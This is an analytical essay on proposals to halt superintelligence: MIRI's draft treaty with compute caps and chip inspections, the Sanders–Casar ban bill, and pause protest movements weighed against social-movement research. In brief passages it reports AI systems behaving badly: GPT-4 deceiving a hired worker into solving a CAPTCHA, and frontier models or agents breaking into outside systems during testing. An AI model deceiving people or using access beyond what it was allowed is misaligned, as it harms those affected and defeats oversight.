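MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared as a preprint in November 2025, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's statement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at a conference in 2026, as a description of what the statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". But the preprint describes the state of AI in August 2025, so the team had probably done much of the work before the statement came out. That makes the treaty a poor example of Alexander's prediction that plans would follow values.

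*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) made an even earlier proposal, a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations on training runs. The paper is dated September 2025, but its recommendations are for the British AI safety summit of November 2023. Only a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single laboratory run jointly by governments, could exceed the cap. Companies working below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to provide evidence that their systems were safe. Regulators would also maintain a "kill switch", a practised routine for detecting an emergency and halting training or withdrawing a model.

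Miotti's consortium is very close to the monopoly that Ball feared. MIRI's draft has the same cap but no such laboratory. Nobody, including governments, may exceed the cap, except for exempted uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A shared international project appears only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

### What the treaty would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot apply that test to a system that does not exist yet, so the draft presumes that any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits are on computation, which inspectors can estimate before a training run begins. MIRI's team would have preferred to limit what systems can do, but notes that nobody can confidently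 predict this before training.

| Size of the training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, if the run modifies an existing model | Forbidden |

A cap on training compute deals with one of Ball's objections, because the enforcer only needs to know how many operations GPT-7's training would take, not whether GPT-7 is a superintelligence. But the cap also stops large models that are harmless.

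The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. People could keep using the models above the cap, because anyone can already download many of them. The separate limit of 10^23 is meant to stop people from substantially retraining them. The treaty would therefore roll training back below its 2025 level, and MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had.

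A cap on computation is not enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which nobody would monitor, could produce what takes 10^24 today. Progress can also jump, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth at once.

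The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers which work is forbidden and punish those who do it anyway. Inspectors could interview people who used to work on forbidden topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in organisations that might be continuing the research under another name.

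MIRI thinks the research ban is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But it admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative to current methods unnoticed. The ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, and the computation limits depend on it.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot watch a training run if they don't know where the chips are. Anyone could keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident. Larger clusters would be subject to the following procedure.

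1. Within 120 days each country finds its clusters, moves them into declared facilities where necessary, and gives the treaty's technical body a register of every chip. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Factories that make AI chips accept monitoring from fabrication onwards, or stop making them. MIRI considers this practical because the supply chain is so narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest features.
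3. Countries give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for its approval.
4. At the declared sites, inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power consumption, or run a declared job again to see whether they get the same result. They can also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.
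5. If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, the chips go off.

This would probably miss some sites. MIRI expects a site with 100,000 H100s to be obvious from its size and electricity use, and thinks intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 100 would need about four months, and one of 1,000 about twelve days. Secret violations are therefore possible, but the limit is low enough that they might not matter at first. The same 1,000 chips would need over three years to reach 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, which gives other countries time to find them. The "breakout time" proposal, modelled on the Iran deal, relies on this delay, and it works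 only if researchers do not make training much more efficient in the meantime.

### Who inspects, and what happens to violators

The technical body keeps the chip register and the list of approved training methods, and it can order a training run paused. An Executive Council sits above it, with the United States and China as initial members. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto the technical body. MIRI expects neither country to rely on anyone else's checks, so both would also run their own, using satellites and spies.

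A country that suspects a hidden site can request a "challenge inspection", and if the Council calls for one, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China, the two countries that most need to check on each other, could each legally block a challenge inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. A refusal under MIRI's rule would at least arouse suspicion, and the draft offers asylum to people who report hidden sites.

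A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states may sabotage or seize equipment, or destroy it by military force. They may do this even to countries that never signed, and without prior permission from the Council, which reviews each action afterwards. Since the review also needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently prevent a finding against itself, a protection other countries would not have.

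MIRI could have left out the military clause, as many treaties do, but says it made the clause explicit because deterrence is central to the design. Yudkowsky was similarly explicit in a 2023 article for Time, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics have quoted the line against him ever since. Anyone who wants a global halt on superintelligence probably needs some plan for a country that refuses, but people can sign a call to "ban superintelligence" without having to say that enforcement might involve airstrikes.

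The exit condition is the vaguest part of the document. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They suggest that states might lift it once researchers have a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and once there is consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power first. These conditions are similar to the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement, but the draft does specify who would decide, since both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to lift the limits.

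### The costs its designers concede

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own proposal. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also accept that a government could abuse the power to watch data centres and researchers.

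They reply to the last point that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history. The number is a guess, but Ball did leave out this comparison. The argument would persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is near, but someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would see a large new surveillance system with no corresponding benefit.

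They admit that there is no political will for the treaty and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill has a different timing problem, because its sponsors announced it before they published the text. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026, and the two men introduced the bill on 23 September. The bill would restrict AI at three levels.

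- It would permanently ban superintelligence, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says it defines in two ways: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.
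- It would pause work on advanced systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

The pause would begin at once. Afterwards, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department. The penalties include prison terms and the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

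The pause can't end until an administration opens the department, so a president could either prolong it or end it quickly. President Trump opposes limits on AI, but a president who refused to staff the department would prolong the pause. Developers who wanted to resume would then have a strong reason to press for the regulator to open, much as seed companies came to favour common European rules. A president could also fill the department with opponents of regulation, who might write one page of permissive rules and end the pause in a month. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but the same people would be in charge of enforcing it.

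### Testing the definition on the systems of 2026

The sponsors' first definition of superintelligence covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day they announced that definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the bill would have permanently banned it as a superintelligence.

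Three weeks later the definition was narrower. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". That gives Astra a better chance of being legal, but it is unclear from either summary whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. A model as strong as Astra might outperform an average adult in most domains but not the specialists.

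The other half of the definition, whether a system could overthrow the government, is too hard to test because letting a system try would be unsafe. MIRI's treaty uses nearly the same words but relies on computation limits instead.

The precursor traits matter most for present systems. Roll Call reports that they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. A test based on deception alone would be easy to meet. In a trial before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out.

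Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, focuses on the first trait, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said when they introduced it that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, then, the frontier laboratories already have systems that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, fund, possess or use, even in-house.

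This may be deliberate. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and he named AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. The ban on internal use would also cover accidents like those of that summer, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during testing. According to the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to have expected developers to alter some models instead of deleting them. But a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that it could cover a product she uses at work.

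Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness is an ordinary standard in criminal law, and a law that punished only deliberate violations would miss the executive who knows the danger and carries on. But the standard is a poor fit for a ban on traits. If MIRI is right that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, an engineer may learn that she has built a forbidden system only by testing it. A jury would then have to decide whether she was reckless by judging how likely the trait had been.

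Developers can know in advance whether they will exceed a limit on computation, but such a limit is only loosely related to danger. The bill's threshold for advanced systems is ten times the treaty's cap, so a model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 would be legal under the bill's pause and illegal under the treaty. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, in about two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^25 now.

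### An American enforcer and foreign developers

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to use export controls to keep others from building it. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the American ban and pause would take effect regardless of what other countries do.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad. An estimate by Scher and colleagues, who want a stricter ban than he does, supports that objection. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a pause by America alone. Even if America and China halted together, another country or company would catch up within a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt on the rest of the world.

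A department with inspectors and prison sentences can penalize American companies for racing, but not a company in Hangzhou. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, it removes only one player's incentive to race. Shulman's objection to a unilateral pause therefore applies to this bill as much as to a slogan, and perhaps more, because American companies would have to obey the bill. Sanders answers that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev. That is a good reason to seek a treaty, but to justify stopping first, he would also have to argue that an American law makes a treaty more likely, for instance by showing Beijing that Washington is serious.

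### The agency as a target

Cappelletti reported endorsements from employees of leading AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely result of continuing as we are. Both gave reasons for banning superintelligence, but neither mentioned the department in the quoted statements.

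Reason mocked the bill as a plan to save humanity that, "naturally, requires creating a new Cabinet department". The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, which would also rule out MIRI's coalition. These attacks are easy to make because many Americans dislike federal departments and international bodies, whatever their purpose. Ball's worry that a regulator would weigh jobs and politics alongside safety is more serious, and the bill does little to address it. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary for refusing to approve a friend's model or for failing to punish a critic's. The advisory board gives scientific advice but, as far as the summaries show, has no vote.

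An independent commission might be less exposed to this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors MIRI cites as a precedent, has five members from both parties who serve fixed terms. Replacing the department with such a body would be easy, which is an advantage of having a written bill. A critic can name the clause that is wrong and the sponsors can change it, whereas Ball and Tegmark could only argue over what the 2025 statement implied. The sponsors had already narrowed one definition between announcing the bill and introducing it, although it isn't known whether critics prompted this.

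The bill also failed to win over some natural allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called earlier that month for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He said the sponsors "deserve credit" but declined to endorse the ban, and asked for "a more measured approach". Since he already wanted enforcement, the institution may not have been what put him off, and he might equally have refused a three-word demand to ban superintelligence.

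Existing polls do not show how many supporters a ban loses by naming an enforcer. To measure this, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample about a ban and the other half about the same ban with a named agency, but no pollster appears to have published such a test. Miotti cites polls from 2023 in which 82% of respondents wanted to slow AI down and 78% supported a "global watchdog", but those were separate questions, and "watchdog" is a friendlier word than "department". Together with the 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar bill in September 2026, these results suggest that the public does not mind an enforcer much. The objections come mainly from politicians, companies and commentators, who have more influence than the public over whether a bill passes.

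Comparing two bills by Sanders also provides little evidence about which approach attracts more votes, because the bills restrict different things and the summer's accidents happened between them. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a separate law to protect the public from AI. The September bill would itself create the regulator. Neither had become law by the midterms.

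### Ready for a crisis

The better argument for writing a detailed ban in advance is that a crisis may leave no time to write one. Scher and colleagues want governments to have measures ready "when world leaders are mobilized". Harrison's history of modified crops partly supports them, since public opinion moved quickly after unplanned shocks, but it also describes a halt that held for years while governments worked out the rules. An AI treaty would be harder to improvise because somebody has to know which chips to count, and 120 days is a short time to find them all.

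But designs for governing AI go out of date quickly. MIRI's team chose its thresholds for the algorithms of 2025 and concentrated on training, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. The team warned that if such models arrived, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models, which is much harder and might become impossible. By November 2026, the assumption that models could not do this was in doubt. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, a government that adopted the 2025 treaty unchanged would limit new training while existing models continued the forbidden research.

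The draft partly allows for this, because its technical body could tighten the thresholds for 30 days without the Council's approval if delay would be dangerous. But that provision helps only after states have signed. Until then, somebody has to keep the text up to date. Unlike a three-word demand, any bill that sets a threshold in computing operations needs the same updating.

### A "skinny bill" for the new Congress

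The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. The Democratic victories in November improved the chances of a successor bill, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

Casar has responded by asking for less. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone as a priority for the new Congress, one that might even attract Republicans. It would forbid letting self-improvement continue unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". This condition for lifting the ban is as loose as any in the open letters. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days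 targets the same practice and is far more exact.

So once Casar, one of the bill's two sponsors, had a chance of passing something, he went back to a short demand. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. The long text can answer that question without everyone who repeats the slogan having to defend a new department, but it has less detail than he needs. According to Reason, "recursive self-improvement" appears in the bill only once, without a definition, and the nearest clause depends on whether a system can "automate or greatly accelerate" research. A skinny bill would have to specify how much acceleration is too much and who may enter a laboratory to measure it.

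## Street protest for a pause and the research on vague demands

Casar can shorten his demand to "Ban RSI" because he can point to a bill when somebody asks how a ban would work. Most people who march against frontier AI have a slogan but no bill. Three groups organised the best-known marches of 2026. One wanted governments to act, another wanted chief executives to, and the third wanted ordinary citizens to.

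### What the marchers asked for

PauseAI started in 2023 as an online chat server. By October 2026 it had member groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *Pull the plug*. It wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty, with verification and a standing body to enforce it, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Its street demands are more modest. In London on 28 February 2026, it asked chief executives to back a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules (PauseAI, 2026). In Berlin on 1 November, it asked the German government to start negotiating an agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

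Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, founded Stop the AI Race. At its first march, in March 2026, protesters walked past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and called for a conditional pause, as Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes the demand that every chief executive of a major laboratory "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. In the two-developer game, such promises would raise each developer's confidence that the other will hold back.

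By July the group also wanted an international agreement that would cover China and leave existing systems in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. On 14 November it asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen five days later, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (2026) reports that a march in Paris that day was planned to go from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Enikos quotes Zack Davis, a former software engineer at the San Francisco march, as saying that a company or country that slows down alone loses its lead.

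Pull the Plug is a British group founded by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. This demand names an institution but no restriction, the reverse of "pause AI", so an assembly could vote to continue development.

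Over the year, the demands became more specific about who must act. Stop the AI Race first asked for promises from company leaders and later for a treaty between two named governments, and PauseAI's German branch asked one government to begin talks. But a call for a treaty does not specify what counts as superintelligence or who would inspect. The March demand was more exact in one respect, because a chief executive could have met it the same day by publishing one sentence that anyone could check. Not every march became more specific. A marcher in London in late November wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. A San Francisco march in September combined a call for a global treaty with a request that the mayor declare a local AI emergency, as Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă* reported.

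| March in 2026 | Organiser | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Stop the AI Race | "Dozens", or nearly 200 by Trazzi's count | Republic World, Financial Express |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Stop the AI Race | About 400, or over 200 | Financial Express, Hindustan Times |
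| San Francisco, mid-September | Not named | Dozens | Mediafax |
| Berlin, 1 November | PauseAI Deutschland | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| San Francisco, 14 November | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | La Nación |
| Paris, 14 November | Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI | About 100, by its own count | La Nación |
| London, late November | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

These crowds are small for cities of this size, but much larger than the one at PauseAI's London protest in May 2024, which drew about 20 people according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Attendance shows no clear trend within 2026. The San Francisco march in November was smaller than the one in July, although the organisers also held events in about 20 other cities that day.

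The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which is named after the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks people to pledge to march for a treaty. The organisers will set a date only once 100,000 people have pledged, which would avoid a small turnout. This is a practical way to address the problem in Chwe's example, where people will march only if enough others do.

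It is unclear whether exact demands attract or repel marchers. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the march in July, would have stayed away from one about "AI BAD". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praises the elegance of the demand for a conditional pause. He is one person, but his case contradicts the assumption that each added detail only loses supporters.

### Leicht's case against a movement

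Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people worried about AI should not build a popular movement at all. Leicht's first reason is that movements struggle to change their demands. Members commit to particular demands and judge their progress by whether they get them, so a leader who changes the demands looks like a traitor, and infighting follows. But researchers do not yet know which AI policies work, and the answer changes with the technology. Leicht says that if a movement had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10^25 training operations, its demand would already have been unworkable. A year later, the Sanders–Casar bill used 10^25 as its threshold for advanced systems.

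Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. The leaders of an AI movement could not easily show supporters why a new policy served the old purpose, because nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction. Supporters might also celebrate the wrong things, such as companies no longer releasing their best models and using them only in-house, which Leicht warns could make matters worse.

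This supports keeping demands short, since "pause AI" has no threshold that could go out of date. But Leicht also thinks vague support is easy to misuse. A politician who hears that voters want AI regulation can give them a law that does little for safety. Causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to large companies, could also take over the movement.

Leicht also worries that organised support looks less genuine than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht believes public opposition to the ban was persuasive because nobody could dismiss it as the work of funded campaigners. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a specific constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

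Events in 2026 support some of this. Pull the Plug has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, which opponents could use against it. The London march in February attracted illustrators angry about copyright and campaigners against data centres. One speaker there talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A volunteer who helps run PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

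However, mixed motives do not yet show that the movement has been captured. Capture would change its demands, but in 2026 they changed in the opposite direction, towards treaties on the most capable systems. Stop the AI Race also switched from a demand on companies to one on governments within eight months, apparently without a split. This is only weak evidence against Leicht's claim that movements cannot change course, because the group is small and most of its supporters probably saw the treaty as a better route to the same goal.

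### PauseAI's reply

According to da Rui and Fournes, policy experts have already given politicians good arguments and detailed proposals, but politicians lack a reason to act on them. In Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. An organised group of voters would supply that support and help any serious safety policy, not only a pause. PauseAI organises around a pause because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand", but it would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

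They list five conditions for a pause:

1. A public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding.
2. Agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is the responsible course.
3. Political will in several major powers.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
5. The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI says it can contribute to the first, third and fifth, and it leaves the framework to policy organisations such as MIRI and ControlAI. So it accepts that a pause needs an institutional design but denies that protesters have to write it. This division of labour is sensible if the designers and the protesters want the same thing. MIRI's draft treaty and the marchers' slogans now match fairly well, and Soares, MIRI's president, took part in the Washington protest on 14 November.

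Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive and one of the two authors, also thinks the demand protects against capture, since a group built around a pause would notice if somebody tried to persuade it to accept something else. This is plausible, but it is in tension with the claim that the group could support any serious policy. Even if PauseAI's leaders are flexible, members who joined to stop the training of new models may see a licensing law as a sell-out, as Leicht predicts.

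A commenter who agreed with most of the post offered a counterexample to the premise that politicians need a constituency. The US government had banned Fable, an AI model, without any visible public campaign for a ban. Fournes replied that such a decision depends on who has influence over the president that month, and that another executive could undo it just as quickly. He is probably right that public support matters more for a lasting treaty than for a single order. But the ban shows that a few officials can restrict frontier AI faster than any movement has.

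### PauseAI's record

Da Rui and Fournes were writing to raise money. PauseAI expected its funds to run out in October 2026, so it had a reason to present its achievements favorably.

Da Rui and Fournes appear to be wrong that people who came to the London march because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. A marcher who was there replied that nobody converged on anything. Participants sat at tables of about eight and described their worries, and one person from each table read out a list. The organisations behind the march had agreed on the demand for a pause before it began.

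PauseAI also says its conference at the European Parliament led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest extending a code of practice towards conditional limits on development. But his suggestion is not binding, and *One year of PauseAI UK* expresses only a hope that PauseAI can work with him to get the changes implemented.

The most promising evidence of a change in a company's conduct involves a narrower complaint. In 2025 the British group wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which 60 policymakers signed. Press coverage revealed that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though it may have intended to do so anyway. If the letter helped, it was by pressing one company about its dealings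 with an existing inspector rather than by making a general call to stop.

Much of the remaining record is activity, such as thousands of emails to politicians and briefings for more than 40 members of the German parliament. PauseAI did all this for under $600,000 over three years, while the Future of Life Institute, by Fournes's figures, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. So the modest results may be due more to PauseAI's small budget than to its strategy.

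The Australian group's location is a bigger difficulty. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when the post appeared, and Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation. One commenter had not donated because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if the push started with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. A member of the group replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose terms that neither side would regard as surrender.

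Recruitment seems to depend more on events than on anything protesters say. Fournes told the Guardian that new volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. This pattern fits PauseAI's argument that somebody has to build the organisation before the crisis arrives, but it also makes a jump in membership poor evidence that the slogan works.

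### Whether winning groups had a clear remedy

In *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988), the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford distinguished diagnosis, in which activists name a problem and whoever is to blame for it, from prognosis, in which they propose a remedy and a way to get it. Activists also need to give people a reason to join in. "AI could kill us all" is a diagnosis, and "pause AI" is a short prognosis.

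Daniel Cress and Snow tested whether this makes a difference in *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization*, published in 2000. They compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and looked for four kinds of gain: seats on bodies that made decisions about homelessness, resources such as office space, rights such as protection from police harassment, and relief such as shelters and housing. They then worked out which combinations of conditions went with each gain, including the organisation's strength, its tactics, its allies in city government, and how clearly it stated the problem and the remedy.

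No single approach worked everywhere, but the groups that won tended to be well organised and to state clearly what the problem was and how to fix it. Whether disruptive protest helped depended on the political support a group had in its city.

This is the most direct evidence that vague demands hurt a protest group. But fifteen groups are few for so many combinations, and a clear remedy may simply be a sign of a competent organisation. The remedies were also things a city could provide, such as another shelter, whereas a mayor can do almost nothing to pause AI. A clear remedy is less than an institutional design, since a homeless group could win a shelter without drafting the rules for inspecting it. So the study supports telling officials exactly what to do, which Trazzi's March demand did, more than it supports writing a treaty.

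William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest*, first published in 1975, examines a sample of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Gamson looked at whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether its members gained anything new. Twenty groups achieved both and 22 achieved neither. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, and those that tried to displace their opponents almost always failed.

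The first finding favours a movement that demands only a pause over one that also campaigns on copyright and water use. The second is less encouraging for campaigners who want to stop frontier AI. They don't want to take over OpenAI, but they want it to give up the work it exists to do, so it will probably resist about as hard as if they were trying to replace it.

Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and came to a different conclusion. After separating out the groups that sought to displace their opponents, he found that organisation and tactics made no difference to whether the others eventually won. Timing did matter, because groups tended to win during national crises. If he is right, the wording of a demand may matter less than whether anybody is making it when a crisis comes. Harrison takes a similar view of the modified-crop protests, attributing much of their effect to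 shocks that had little to do with the crops.

### Occupy Wall Street

Occupy Wall Street is the usual example of a movement without agreed demands. Protesters camped in a New York park from September 2011 until the police cleared them out in November, and similar camps appeared in other cities. The protesters opposed the power of the richest 1% but refused to settle on a list of demands. Da Rui and Fournes cite Occupy as what PauseAI should not become, a crowd that shares a grievance but has no clear request.

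Sarah Gaby and Neal Caren found in *The Rise of Inequality* (2016) that the Occupy protests led newspapers to pay more attention to inequality, and that the effect outlasted the camps. Ruth Milkman, Stephanie Luce and Penny Lewis interviewed activists and surveyed marchers in New York for *Changing the Subject* (2013). Some activists considered the lack of demands a strength because it let people with quite different grievances join.

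It is much harder to trace a law to Occupy. The clearest later success on low pay came from a campaign by fast-food workers in New York, who went on strike in November 2012 for $15 an hour and a union. In 2016, New York and California passed laws to raise their minimum wages to $15 in stages. Occupy may have made those laws easier to pass, as Elmore's side would predict, but passing them took a second campaign with a precise demand and the backing of a large union.

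The first half of this sequence may already be over for AI. Large majorities of Americans say that AI is developing too fast or needs regulation, and newspapers cover the danger every week. If Occupy is a guide, another vague protest would mostly add to this attention, and a campaign for a specific demand, like the one for a $15 minimum wage, would now be more useful. But the $15 campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack. A state could raise its minimum wage without needing China to do the same, and an underpaid worker could see from her payslip that her employer was breaking the law.

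### When an extreme group helps a moderate one

Another defence of simple opposition is that it makes moderate proposals look reasonable. If some people demand a permanent ban on all advanced AI, a licensing agency may seem like a sensible compromise. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the extreme group discredits everyone associated with it.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, which was radical for only some of them. Those who read about a radical group supported the moderate group more than other participants did, because it seemed less extreme by comparison.

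The experiments varied the radical group's agenda and tactics separately. The radical group's use of property damage or violence made the moderates look better, but its extreme aims did not. This weakens the idea that a sweeping demand by itself makes a detailed law look moderate, and the suggestion that the 2023 pause letter helped the one-sentence extinction statement by making it look mild.

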